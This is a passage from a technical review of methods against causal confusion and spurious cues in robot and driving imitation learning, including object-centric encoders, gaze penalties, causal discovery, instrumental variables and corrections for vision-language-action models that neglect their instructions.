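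Adding slots helped only partly. The researchers varied the number of slots in the frozen encoder and trained a new policy for each setting. Success with distractors rose from 34% with four slots to 60% with 20, but success without distractors fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61% with 20. In a simple scene, the extra slots can split one object into several pieces, which gives the policy more vectors to process. To choose the number of slots, a designer therefore needs some idea of how cluttered the robot's surroundings will be.

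Objects can also disappear from view. When Li and colleagues trained their policy to stack one cube on another, it succeeded only 5.3% of the time. In 72% of test runs it never grasped the first cube, which they attribute to the arm hiding the cube from one of the cameras as it approached. Their method computes slots afresh for each image, so the policy loses track of an object when it is hidden.

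### Selecting the relevant objects

Slots form without any information about the task. Other methods use pretrained vision models to pick out objects more deliberately. *VIOLA* (Zhu, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that proposes regions likely to contain objects and gives these regions to a transformer policy, which learns how much to attend to each. It reports a success rate 45.8% above that of the best earlier imitation methods. However, only the cloning loss determines which regions matter, so the policy would attend to a region containing a brake light because that region predicts the action.

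*Learning Generalizable Manipulation Policies with Object-Centric 3D Representations* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces GROOT, which gives the policy only the objects that matter for the task. It outlines these objects in the image, tracks the outlines from frame to frame and discards everything else, such as an irrelevant lamp. Because the designer specifies what to keep instead of what to mask out, GROOT can exclude cues that nobody has thought of. It may also exclude a cause that nobody has thought of, such as an obstacle in the robot's way.

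*STORM* (2026) takes the list of objects from the instruction. A language-processing program extracts the nouns, the method adds "robot arm", and each noun guides a slot. For "put the spoon on the towel", the policy would get slots for the spoon, the towel and the arm. This needs no manual labels, but an instruction rarely includes everything a careful person would respond to, such as a glass standing next to the towel.

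Chapin and colleagues also tried a segmentation-based encoder, but it failed to learn useful policies. To make the comparison fair, they restricted it to each object's appearance and left out its position. A robot would struggle to pick up an object without knowing its position, so this failure is weak evidence against segmentation in general. The researchers also found that the outlines were unstable over time and too slow to compute for responsive control. *STORM* adds information from each slot's outline to the slot and reports that this improves results.

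### When the cue is not an object

The assumption that a spurious cue fills only a few parts of the scene fails for camera angle. In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, where the viewpoint determined which task the robot carried out, moving the camera changed the apparent position, size and shape of everything in the image, so every slot contains information about the viewpoint. OREO has the same problem. If the viewpoint is visible in regions covered by 20 different codes, OREO drops all of them together in only about one in a million training examples.

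To handle changes in camera angle, GROOT uses a depth camera to convert the pixels of each outlined object into 3D points, according to the dissertation *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025). If the camera's position is known, the system can express these points in coordinates that don't depend on it. Zhu and colleagues report that GROOT handled new backgrounds, camera positions and objects better than both end-to-end policies and methods based on object proposals.

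This requires a calibrated depth camera and knowing in advance that viewpoint should not matter. It may also leave traces of the viewpoint, because a camera captures only the side of an object facing it. A policy could in principle infer the camera's position from which side is missing, although this would be much harder than inferring it from the image.

### A planner with a perfect list of objects

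Real encoders separate objects imperfectly, so their failures don't show whether the basic idea is sound. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) provides a cleaner test. Its driving planner receives the exact position, orientation, speed and type of each relevant object in the CARLA simulator, along with a simple map of the road, rather than camera images. It drives well by the usual measures, scoring 92.4 on a standard benchmark where the expert program scores 97.0. The researchers then altered individual objects and watched how the plan changed.

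The planner had learned to steer around construction sites, each marked by a warning sign with cones behind it. When the researchers removed the cones, its planned path ran straight into the sign. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. The sites in the training data varied so little that the planner could learn to swerve whenever cones appeared, whether or not anything blocked its path.

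Randomly hiding objects during training, as OREO does with codes, might have made this planner respond to the sign as well as the cones, but it would not have taught the planner that the site's location matters. Location is a property of a relevant object, so no method that keeps or discards whole objects can separate the location from the object.

The planner also used the car's own orientation as a shortcut. The expert starts to pull out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the demonstrations a car that has already turned can safely continue. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car by hand in four scenes with oncoming traffic. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, even though the way was blocked. Like the brake light, the car's angle is an effect of the expert's earlier decision, but a planner also needs it to steer. Training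 on artificially shifted and rotated positions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

A cue can also consist of several objects together. In one CARLA scenario, a parked vehicle pulls out in front of the car, and the arrangement of parked vehicles there occurs nowhere else. The planner learned to respond to this arrangement by braking before the vehicle had moved. Braking early made the simulator delay the vehicle's pull-out, which left the car closer to it than in any demonstration. The planner then accelerated into the vehicle.

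Even with perfect object inputs, Gerstenecker and colleagues had to exclude the car's current speed by hand because preliminary tests showed that causal confusion outweighed its benefits. The object list made the shortcuts much easier to find, since removing a cone from a list is simpler than removing it convincingly from a video. They mainly call for richer and more varied training data, but also want better ways to represent details that the object list leaves out, such as roadside fences.

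### Using the expert's gaze

The methods so far infer the parts of a scene from images, instructions or a designer's choices. *GABRIL* instead records where the expert looks, on the assumption that people look at what they are responding to. The designer doesn't have to name a cue or divide the scene into objects, but the expert has to wear or sit in front of an eye tracker while demonstrating. The method needs no further queries to the expert, but it can't be applied to existing recordings that lack gaze data.

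For each frame $i$, the method builds a map $g_i$ that is bright where the expert looked. It places a soft spot at the gaze position $(u_i, v_i)$ and adds fainter, wider spots for the frames just before and after:

$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\ \mathcal{N}\big([u_{i+j}, v_{i+j}],\ \gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|} I\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution over the image, $\gamma$ sets the size of the spots, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers below 1 that control how quickly the spots fade and spread. Rescaling $\bar g_i$ to lie between 0 and 1 gives $g_i$. Earlier frames matter because people remember what they have just looked at, and later frames matter because people often look at an object shortly before it becomes important.

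The policy's image encoder $\psi$ also produces a map, which shows how strongly it responds to each part of the image. Call this map $\phi(\psi(x_i))$. Training adds a penalty for the difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\phi(\psi(x_i)) - g_i\big\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloning loss and $M$ is the number of pixels. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

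The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and tested the method with and without the previous action drawn on the screen. They also trained OREO on the same recordings. The table shows the average improvement over plain behavior cloning in the same condition.

| Method | Original games | Previous action drawn on screen |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Gaze penalty | 13.0% | 27.1% |
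| Both | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The two methods did equally well on the original games. Planting the cue doubled the gaze penalty's advantage over plain cloning but not OREO's, which again suggests that OREO's benefit has little to do with the planted cue. However, even with the planted cue, the gaze penalty scored almost the same as plain cloning on RoadRunner and UpNDown.

This is a favorable test for gaze, because the two conditions appear to use the same play sessions, with the previous action added to the images afterwards. If so, the players couldn't have looked at the spurious cue, whereas real drivers do look at their dashboards. The researchers accept that a spurious cue can distract an expert, in which case the penalty would draw the policy's attention to it.

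With 71 minutes of human driving in CARLA, the method improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new weather and lighting. Recording gaze for every demonstration may not be necessary, since the method still performed reasonably well on two Atari games with only 20% of the gaze data.

Gaze shows where in the image the expert looked, but not which property of that place the expert responded to. Drivers look at a construction site whether or not it blocks their path, so a gaze map would not have corrected the planner that swerved around a site in the other lane. Gaze also doesn't show whether the expert was responding to the present frame or an earlier one, and the researchers state that their method is not designed for the copycat problem.

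## Causal discovery from recorded demonstrations

Gaze tracking needs special equipment, and object-centric methods divide a scene into parts without identifying which parts the expert responds to. *Causal discovery* tries to infer which inputs the expert responds to from statistical patterns in the demonstrations. For behavior cloning, it only has to find the inputs that directly affect the expert's action, not the full causal graph. With $n$ inputs, the answer is a binary mask of length $n$, so there are $2^n$ candidates. A method can find the mask first and then train a policy on the selected inputs, or learn both together.

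### Conditional independence and faithfulness

Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, neither gives any more information about the other. In the simplified drive, where the expert brakes exactly when a pedestrian is there, the brake light shares 0.71 bits with the expert's action. But the light only repeats the previous action, so it adds nothing once the previous frame and action are known. The pedestrian still adds 0.29 bits, because one may have just appeared or left. A test that conditions on the past therefore keeps the pedestrian and discards the light. With the camera that misreads pedestrians 10% of the time, ordinary cloning follows the light, but the test would still keep the pedestrian reading and discard the light, because the reading adds about 0.12 bits and the light adds none.

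Drawing causal conclusions from such tests requires *faithfulness*, the assumption that the data contain only the conditional independencies that the causal graph implies. If the graph has an arrow from the pedestrian to the action, no set of other variables should make the two independent. Redundant inputs violate this assumption. In the short clips where nothing changes, the pedestrian and the light always agree, so once one is known, the other adds no information about the action, and a test may reject the real cause.

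### Why the test rejects everything in MountainCar

De Haan and colleagues applied this test to their MountainCar demonstrations, to which they had added the previous action as a spurious cue. Besides the mutual information given earlier, they measured how much information each input still provides about the expert's action once the previous observation and action are known.

| Input | Bits shared with the action | Bits shared given the past |
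|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (spurious) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

Given the past, all three inputs look almost independent of the action, so none of them passes the test for being a cause. Ranking them doesn't help either, because the spurious cue scores 0.027 bits, higher than both real causes. Its true score must be zero, since the previous action is part of the past, so the 0.027 bits are estimation error.

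This happens because the simulator computes the car's new state exactly from its old state and the last action, so observing the present adds no information once the past is known. The test therefore rejects the real causes for the same reason that it correctly rejects the brake light. Such deterministic inputs are common in imitation learning. For example, a robot's goal may stay fixed throughout a demonstration, so it can be inferred completely from the past even though it influences what the expert does.

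De Haan and colleagues conclude that causal discovery from recordings alone is inapplicable in such settings. Their measurements rule out tests that condition on the past, including those in the widely used PC algorithm, which removes the arrow between two variables if they are independent given any set of other variables. The measurements don't rule out a test that conditions only on the other current inputs. If the expert program chooses its action from the car's current state, the previous action adds no information about that choice once the state is known.

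### One network for every possible mask

De Haan and colleagues instead trained a single network to act under any mask $G$:

$$\pi_G(x) = f_\phi\big([\,x \odot G,\ G\,]\big), \qquad \min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{G}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\phi([\,x\odot G,\ G\,]),\, a\big)\Big]$$

The product $x \odot G$ sets the inputs masked by $G$ to zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can tell a masked input from one that happens to be zero. Each training step uses a random mask, and the finished network contains a policy for every mask.

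The cloning loss can't select the right one, because a policy that sees every input can always fit the expert at least as well as a policy that sees fewer. One version of the method therefore adds a preference for small masks. This *variational causal discovery* learns a probability distribution $q$ over masks:

$$\max_{q,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{G\sim q}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi_G(a_i\mid x_i) + \log p(G)\Big] + H(q), \qquad p(G)\propto \exp\Big(-\sum_k G_k\Big)$$

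The first term favors masks that predict the expert well. The *sparsity prior* $p(G)$ favors masks with few causes (the paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign this requires). The entropy $H(q)$ keeps the distribution from settling on a single mask too early.

Preferring few causes helps only if the real cause predicts the action better than the spurious cue. With the perfect camera, the pedestrian alone predicts the expert's action exactly, so a sparsity penalty removes the light. With the poor camera, the remaining uncertainty about the action is 0.17 bits per frame given both cues, 0.29 given only the light and 0.47 given only the camera's reading. A penalty strong enough to remove one cue would therefore remove the camera's reading and keep the light.

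In the experiments, variational discovery sped up the early part of the search on MountainCar, but on Hopper it did no better than drawing masks uniformly. The method chose the final mask through interaction, in one of two ways. The first avoids testing every mask by giving each input a weight, scoring a mask by the sum of its weights, and fitting the weights to the rewards earned in trial runs. It found the correct causes on both tasks within a few tens of runs. The second asks the expert about situations in which the candidate policies disagree most. It also found the causes on both tasks but was ineffective on the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for earning reward.

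A mask can separate causes from spurious cues only if they occupy different inputs. This is why the search did worse after a rotation mixed MountainCar's three inputs, even though a rotation loses no information. For images, de Haan and colleagues used a *β-VAE*, an autoencoder trained with a penalty that favors codes in which each number represents a separate factor of the scene. It compressed each Pong image to 30 numbers, which still allows about a billion masks.

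Park and colleagues ran this method without interaction on their 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. Its mean score was 71.7% of human performance, slightly below plain cloning's 73.2% and well below OREO's score. It beat cloning on some games, such as BankHeist (653.5 against 442.1), but did far worse on others, such as PrivateEye (305.3 against 2681.8). Allowing interaction improved the results only slightly, so the missing rewards were probably not the main problem. Park and colleagues suspect that the β-VAE failed to separate the factors.

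### Two causes of a car's speed

Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to select the causes of an expert driver's speed from recordings alone. An existing imitation-learning planner produces the car's path, and their model sets the speed. A β-VAE compresses a top-down drawing of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers. A statistical test then selects the numbers that affect the expert's speed, and a small network predicts the next speed from their last three values. A controller applies the throttle or brake to reach that speed.

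The test uses *Granger causality*, an idea from economics. A series $X$ Granger-causes a series $Y$ if the history of $X$ improves predictions of $Y$ beyond what all other information allows. If $\sigma_Y(h\mid\Omega)$ is the mean squared error when predicting $Y$ from information $\Omega$, $h$ steps ahead, the condition is

$$\sigma_Y\big(h \mid \Omega_t\big) < \sigma_Y\big(h \mid \Omega_t \setminus \{X_0,\dots,X_t\}\big) \quad \text{for some } h>0$$

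This test identifies causes only under *causal sufficiency*, the assumption that the data include every variable that might influence the outcome. Without it, a cue can pass the test just because it comes before the outcome. For example, a dashboard brake light comes on before the car slows down, so it could improve predictions of speed if the data left out the brake pedal and the pedestrian the driver is braking for. Samsami and colleagues left out traffic lights, arguing that in busy simulated towns a car near a light usually has another car in front of it.

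The test selected two of the 128 numbers. Varying them and decoding the result showed that one changed the positions of the cars in front and behind, and the other changed how many cars were in front. Samsami and colleagues then tested the model on 100 routes in each of two towns in the CARLA simulator. The table shows how often the car hit another car or got stuck.

| Method | Town used for training | New town |
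|---|---|---|
| Existing planner alone | 65% | 74% |
| Planner that accounts for its own uncertainty | 77% | 83% |
| Causal Imitative Model | 20% | 38% |
| Same model, using all 128 numbers | 22% | 42% |
| Same model, with an ordinary autoencoder | 81% | 78% |

The model did much better than the earlier planners, but selecting causes contributed little. Using all 128 numbers raised the failure rate by only two points in the first town and four in the second. The β-VAE mattered far more, since the car got stuck on most routes with an ordinary variational autoencoder. Withholding the car's past speed from the speed network may also have helped, because that cue often leads to copying.

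Selection made a clearer difference when the researchers adapted the speed network to a third town with only 100 samples. The failure rate was 29% with two inputs and 38% with all 128. This is a practical benefit, but a network with fewer inputs usually needs less data whether or not those inputs are causes.

### Looking for causes in a single domain

The invariance methods described earlier need groups of recordings that differ in how strongly the spurious cue is linked to the action. Chen, Liang and Lin (2024) point out in *DIGIC* that these methods can't detect the cue if the link is equally strong in every group. *DIGIC* instead looks for conditional independence among the inputs within one group.

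It estimates an undirected graph that joins two variables if they remain dependent given all the others. In general, a variable's neighbors include its causes and its effects. But the observation comes before the action, so no input can be an effect of the current action, and the action's neighbors should be its direct causes.

For normally distributed variables, the inverse of the covariance matrix gives such a graph, where a zero means that two variables are independent given the others. DIGIC trains a neural network to transform the data so that this also works approximately for other distributions. The resulting mask selects the inputs for an ordinary cloned policy. DIGIC trains the mask and the policy together on the imitation loss and keeps the mask fixed at deployment.

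In the simplified drive, this works only if the camera captures the pedestrian accurately. With the perfect camera, the light's correlation with the action disappears once the pedestrian is held fixed, so the light is not a neighbor. With the poor camera, the light's correlation with the action is still 0.78 when the reading is held fixed, while the reading's is only 0.50 when the light is held fixed. DIGIC would keep both inputs, because the true cause is partly hidden and the light provides information about it.

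The method assumes faithfulness as well as access to the causes. Chen and colleagues defend faithfulness by noting that models that violate it have measure zero, so a model with randomly chosen parameters would almost never violate it. This defense is weak for simulators and machines, because their exact rules are not chosen at random. The guarantee also requires that the demonstrations cover every value the causes will take when the policy is deployed, and that new domains differ only through changes to observed variables other than the action and outcome.

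Chen and colleagues tested DIGIC on six simulated control tasks, training on one domain and testing on another. They used two kinds of spurious features. One was a label identifying the domain, and the other, following the design of Bica and colleagues, was a set of inputs tied to real state variables by a domain-specific multiplier. DIGIC generally earned more reward in the new domain than plain cloning or the method of de Haan and colleagues, and in most tasks it came close to the expert in the original domain.

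It identified the domain label as spurious in all six tasks, but only 6 of the 16 scaled inputs, with none identified in MountainCar, Acrobot or Lunar Lander. The label is easier to identify because it presumably never changes within one domain and so can't correlate with anything. If each scaled input is an exact multiple of a real state variable, the two carry the same information, and no independence test on one domain can determine which of them the expert used. The successes on Hopper and HalfCheetah would then need another explanation.

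The approach may be more useful when combined with environment labels. On two tasks, Chen and colleagues added a spurious feature that stayed the same across the training domains. The IRM objective then did no better than plain cloning in a new domain, while IRM combined with DIGIC did best.

### Balancing the recordings

*Confounder balancing* changes the weights of the recorded frames to imitate an experiment. In a randomized trial, patients who receive a drug resemble those who don't, so a difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, apply this idea to every input at once. For features that are either present or absent, the weights $w$ should make the following quantity small:

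$$\sum_j \Big\|\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[x_{-j}\mid x_j=1\big] - \mathbb{E}_w\big[x_{-j}\mid x_j=0\big]\ \Big\|^2$$

Here $x_{-j}$ stands for all features except feature $j$, and $\mathbb{E}_w$ is a weighted average. When the sum is zero, frames with and without any given feature have the same weighted averages for all other features. Shen and colleagues learn the weights together with a logistic regression on the weighted data, so that features with a real effect should get the large coefficients. They assume that causal relations are stable across domains.

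In the simplified drive with a perfect camera, the pedestrian and the light disagree in 5% of frames. Balancing multiplies the weight of those frames by 19, so the light matches the action only half the time, while the pedestrian always does. With the poor camera, balancing makes the light and the camera's reading independent, but the light still matches the action in 84% of the weighted frames, while the reading matches the action in only 66%, so the regression would favor the light. Like other reweighting methods, balancing can't help in the clips where nothing changes.

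This method had a mean score of −45.9% on Park and colleagues' Atari games, where 0% is random play. In Pong it scored −21, the worst possible result. It beat plain cloning only on Asterix and ChopperCommand. Park and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of causal inference from images. Plain cloning does nothing about spurious cues and still scored 73.2%, so the method must have lost information needed to play at all. The result is therefore poor evidence about how balancing performs when the inputs are a few meaningful variables, which is closer to the setting of the formula.

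### Randomizing the starting state

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use a limited experiment instead. Their method needs demonstrations that begin from randomly chosen states, but no expert queries, rewards or causal graph. At the start of a demonstration, no earlier action has had any effect, so only the way the episode was set up could make a spurious cue correlate with the state. Randomizing the initial state removes that correlation.

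Their method first trains a β-VAE on images from a policy that acts at random. It then checks each number $o$ in the code for the first frame of the expert's demonstrations. It keeps $o$ if at least one variable $s$ of the starting state, such as a joint angle, satisfies

$$s \not\perp\!\!\!\perp o \quad\text{and}\quad s \not\perp\!\!\!\perp a_{t} \ \text{ for some early action } a_t$$

The symbol $\not\perp\!\!\!\perp$ means "is not independent of". The expert responds to what the image reveals about the state, so a real cause must depend on some part of the state that also affects the action. A mark showing the previous action does not depend on any part of the first state, so the method removes it.

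Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under their assumptions, the test never removes a real cause, though it may keep spurious cues. Their assumptions include that the expert follows a rule that doesn't change over time and reacts within a known number of steps. The designer also has to record the underlying state variables, not just images.

The experiments used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-joint arm to a target. In both, a colored mark in the image showed the previous action. The method clearly outperformed plain cloning on both tasks. On the pole task, it correctly removed the β-VAE's code for the mark and performed nearly as well as a policy for which the mark had been covered by hand. A gap remained on the arm task, probably because the β-VAE had not fully separated the mark from the rest of the scene.

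The method is offline in the sense that it needs no trial runs by the learned policy. But it requires demonstrations recorded from randomized starting states, which rules out most existing datasets. Such states are easy to arrange for a robot arm but not for a car on a public road, where the starting state includes the surrounding traffic.

### When the recordings omit a common cause

A mask only selects which recorded inputs the policy uses, so it can't undo a hidden confounder's influence on a variable the policy needs. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drone pilot trying to fly straight in a persistent wind. The wind affects both the drone's position and its recorded heading, so a cloned policy may learn to turn further left whenever the drone is already on the left.

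Their remedy is an *instrumental variable*, a recorded quantity that affects the current state, has no connection to the hidden noise, and affects the action only through the current state. An earlier state can meet these conditions if it precedes the noise.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let $z$ be the drone's earlier distance from its path, $u$ a lasting gust, and $s = z + u$ its current distance. The pilot intends to correct half the distance, but the same gust disturbs the recorded correction, so $a = -0.5s + u$. Suppose $z$ and $u$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

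$$\text{cloning: } \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]} = \frac{-1+1}{2} = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{instrument: } \frac{\mathbb{E}[za]}{\mathbb{E}[zs]} = \frac{-0.5}{1} = -0.5$$

Cloning produces a policy that doesn't respond to the distance at all, while the instrument recovers the right rule because the gusts average out among flights with the same earlier distance, leaving the pilot's response. More generally, the policy should satisfy $\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi(s_t)\mid s_{t-1}] = 0$. Swamy and colleagues present one algorithm that can use a simulator and another, ResiduIL, that needs only recordings. Both compared favorably with cloning on simulated control tasks.

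To choose an early enough state, the designer must know how long the noise lasts. The designer must also assume that the noise simply adds to the action. The instrument also fails if the expert responds directly to the past, as the driver does halfway through overtaking.

DML-IL, the method of Shao and colleagues, also handles information that only the expert has, such as seasonal demand in their airline pricing example. If the noise lasts $k$ steps, the instrument is the whole history up to $k$ steps ago. A model learns to generate possible continuations of that history. The policy then trains on these instead of the recorded continuations, which contain the actual noise. The policy also takes the history as input, so it can partly infer what the expert knew.

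DML-IL outperformed both cloning and an adapted version of ResiduIL on the pricing task and three simulated robots. Cloning was close to random on the pricing task. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, because older history is less informative about the present. When the noise lasted 20 steps, its pricing policy was little better than that of ResiduIL, which ignores the seasonal demand. The designer has to supply $k$ or an upper bound on it, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this generally can't be verified from data. They also warn against using the method in healthcare, where hidden influences often don't simply add to the action.

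*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* instead requires a causal diagram that marks where hidden variables act. An algorithm uses the diagram to find inputs that block every non-causal path between the action and the outcome. The full calculation is impractical for tasks with a thousand steps, so the method solves it for a short window and reuses the answer. This assumes that influences last only a few steps and follow the same pattern throughout the task.

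In the medium maze, cloning usually reached the goal without the wind-disturbed compass and almost never with it. For a humanoid robot, excluding the misleading vibration sensor raised cloning's success only from 5.4% to 10.4%. The paper's two new algorithms did better on most tasks (90.7% and 84.3% in the medium maze, against 77.9% for cloning without the compass), but they are not offline because they need trial runs.

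The researchers knew the diagram for these tasks because they had built the environments. The diagram's practical effect was to exclude one sensor they had designed to mislead. On a real robot, a designer who didn't know that the wind affects the compass would leave out the arrow from wind to compass, and the algorithm could then let the policy use the compass.

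## Letting a pretrained model indicate the relevant cues

A designer who can't draw a causal diagram or name the spurious cue could use a model that has learned about the world from other data. A model trained on captioned images can usually distinguish a spoon from a fork, and can identify the fork as irrelevant when the instruction is to pick up the spoon. Some researchers build the policy from such a model, and others use one to mark the relevant parts of the image. Designers fine-tuning a language model can use what it has already learned about an unwanted behavior to keep that behavior from becoming its default.

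### Policies that work without their instructions

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model trained on images and text. Developers then train it on robot demonstrations to output motor commands. This second stage is behavior cloning, so it rewards the model for using any cue that predicts the expert's action, regardless of what the model learned before. The robots described earlier that chose their task by camera viewpoint or reached for an object's old location used models of this kind.

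In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which the models had been fine-tuned. They first deleted the instruction, then replaced it with one for a different task that was possible in the same scene. The table shows success rates.

| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the old task |
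|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The models' high success without an instruction is partly due to the benchmark. In three of LIBERO's four task groups, the scene strongly hints at the task, so the demonstrations barely distinguish a policy that reads the instruction from one that recognizes the scene. In the fourth group, the scene is always the same, and without an instruction all three models succeeded about 10% of the time or less. The new instructions are a better test of whether the models follow instructions, and all three mostly carried on with the old task. In one group of these tests, removing the old task's object from the scene raised average success from 20% to 40%, so the models could do some of the new tasks but went for the familiar object when it was there.

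Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, found the same problem with a single object on a real table. They fine-tuned several models on 2,000 demonstrations, each showing one grocery item with an instruction to put it in a bin. They then asked for an item that wasn't on the table, such as mustard when only ketchup was there. The robot picked up the wrong item anyway, often in more than 75% of trials. This isn't surprising, because picking up whatever is on the table fits all 2,000 demonstrations.

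There are two proposed explanations for why the models rely on the image more than the instruction when both predict the action. Fang and colleagues point out that an instruction takes up a few dozen of the model's input units, while the images take up hundreds or thousands. Xing and colleagues found that images differed much more than instructions across the sub-datasets of the pooled robot data they studied, and they suggest this matters because networks tend to learn from the inputs that vary most. No experiment has isolated either effect in a full-sized model.

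### Comparing the policy with and without its instruction

If a policy underuses its instruction, one remedy is to measure what the instruction contributes and amplify it. Fang and colleagues run the policy twice on the same image, once with the instruction and once without, and combine the two actions:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is the ordinary policy, and larger values exaggerate the instruction's effect. The action without the instruction can come from the same model or from a separate one trained only on images. The separate model worked better. With it, π0.5 did the new task 21.7% of the time, up from 13.2%, and the old task 36.2% of the time, down from 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, probably because its instructions had almost no effect to amplify.

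Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, build on this idea. Their base model is π0.5, which produces actions by *flow matching*. Like a diffusion policy, it starts from random noise and refines it in steps, and at each step the network outputs a velocity $v$ that says how to change the current draft of the action. CofactVLA computes this velocity with and without the instruction. It then splits the first into a part that points along the second and a perpendicular part $v_\perp$, and adds extra weight to the perpendicular part:

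$$v_\perp = v_{\text{with}} - \frac{\langle v_{\text{with}},\, v_{\text{without}}\rangle}{\|v_{\text{without}}\|^2}\,v_{\text{without}}, \qquad v = v_{\text{with}} + \gamma\, v_\perp$$

Suppose there are only two directions, one toward a familiar bowl and the other, at a right angle, toward the cup that the instruction asks for. The velocity is (1, 0), straight at the bowl, without the instruction and (0.8, 0.3) with it. From these velocities, CofactVLA outputs (0.8, 0.9) at the paper's setting of $\gamma = 2$, and the earlier formula gives (0.4, 0.9) with $\omega = 3$.

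The step leaves the pull toward the bowl at 0.8 and triples the pull toward the cup, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as projecting the visual bias away. They argue that this is safer than extrapolating, which can push the action far outside anything the robot has practiced. But if the cup is in exactly the opposite direction from the bowl and the instruction only reduces the velocity to (0.4, 0), the perpendicular part is zero and CofactVLA changes nothing, while the other formula gives (−0.8, 0) and turns the arm around. Such exact alignment is unlikely in real actions, which have many more dimensions.

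A second step works on the features inside the model. For each of two late layers, CofactVLA computes how the features vary with the instruction ($\Sigma_{\text{with}}$) and without it ($\Sigma_{\text{without}}$). The directions $U$ along which they vary more without the instruction are its estimate of the visual shortcut, and it removes part of the features $F$ along those directions:

$$F' = F - \beta\,(FU)\,U^\top, \qquad U = \text{leading eigenvectors of } \Sigma_{\text{without}} - \Sigma_{\text{with}}$$

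The best value of $\beta$ was 0.15, which leaves 85% of the suspected shortcut in place, and success already fell at 0.2. The paper proves that this step isolates the spurious features, but the proof assumes most of what one would want to establish, namely that spurious and relevant features lie in perpendicular directions and that the spurious ones have the larger eigenvalues.

In real-robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on about 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks and ran 100 trials per task. In familiar scenes, their method averaged 90.8% success, compared with 71.0% for π0.5. With new tablecloths, extra objects or reworded instructions, it averaged 75.8%, compared with 23.5% for π0.5. On one task, π0.5's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when the plates and tablecloth changed.

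The reason the method works is less clear. The comparisons that remove one step at a time use the standard LIBERO tasks, where the full method scored 98.5%, the first step alone 98.0%, the second alone 97.5% and neither 97.0%. π0.5 succeeds on these tasks half the time with no instruction, so they are a weak test of whether a policy follows language. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes, CofactVLA scored 69.1%, but the paper gives no score for π0.5, the model CofactVLA started from. The real-robot tests mostly changed how the scene looked, so part of the gain may come from general robustness to unfamiliar images.

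CofactVLA doesn't require anyone to name the spurious cue, and the cue doesn't have to be an object. A camera angle that predicts the task would show up in the action the model takes without an instruction. The designer does have to know that the instruction is a cause and that the policy neglects it. This doesn't help with the brake light, since no instruction tells the driver when to brake. The brake light and the pedestrian are both in the image, and each affects the policy in the same way with or without the text.

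Another option is to prompt a pretrained model to control the robot, without behavior cloning. Guo and colleagues, whose correction network was described earlier, did this in simulation with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model they didn't fine-tune. It succeeded 99.6% of the time on selected LIBERO-Plus tasks. Because the tasks were selected, this result can't be compared with CofactVLA's 69.1%, but a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on a set of demonstrations can't have learned their spurious cues through fine-tuning.

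### Painting out irrelevant objects

A separate model can also determine the policy's visual input. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduced BYOVLA, which edits the camera image while the robot is working and leaves the policy unchanged.

At the start of a task, it gives GPT-4o the image, the instruction and five worked examples, and asks for a list of irrelevant objects and backgrounds. A segmentation model outlines each of them. BYOVLA then checks whether the policy cares about each outlined region $r$. It blurs an object, or adds noise to a background, and measures how far the planned movement shifts:

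$$\Delta(r) = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big\|a^k_t - \tilde a^k_t\big\|$$

Here $a$ and $\tilde a$ are the planned gripper movements for the original and altered images, $T$ is the length of the plan, and $K$ is the number of plans sampled (five for a policy with random outputs). If an object shifts the plan by 2 millimeters or more, an image-editing model paints it out. For a background, the method tries new colors until the shift is below 1 millimeter.

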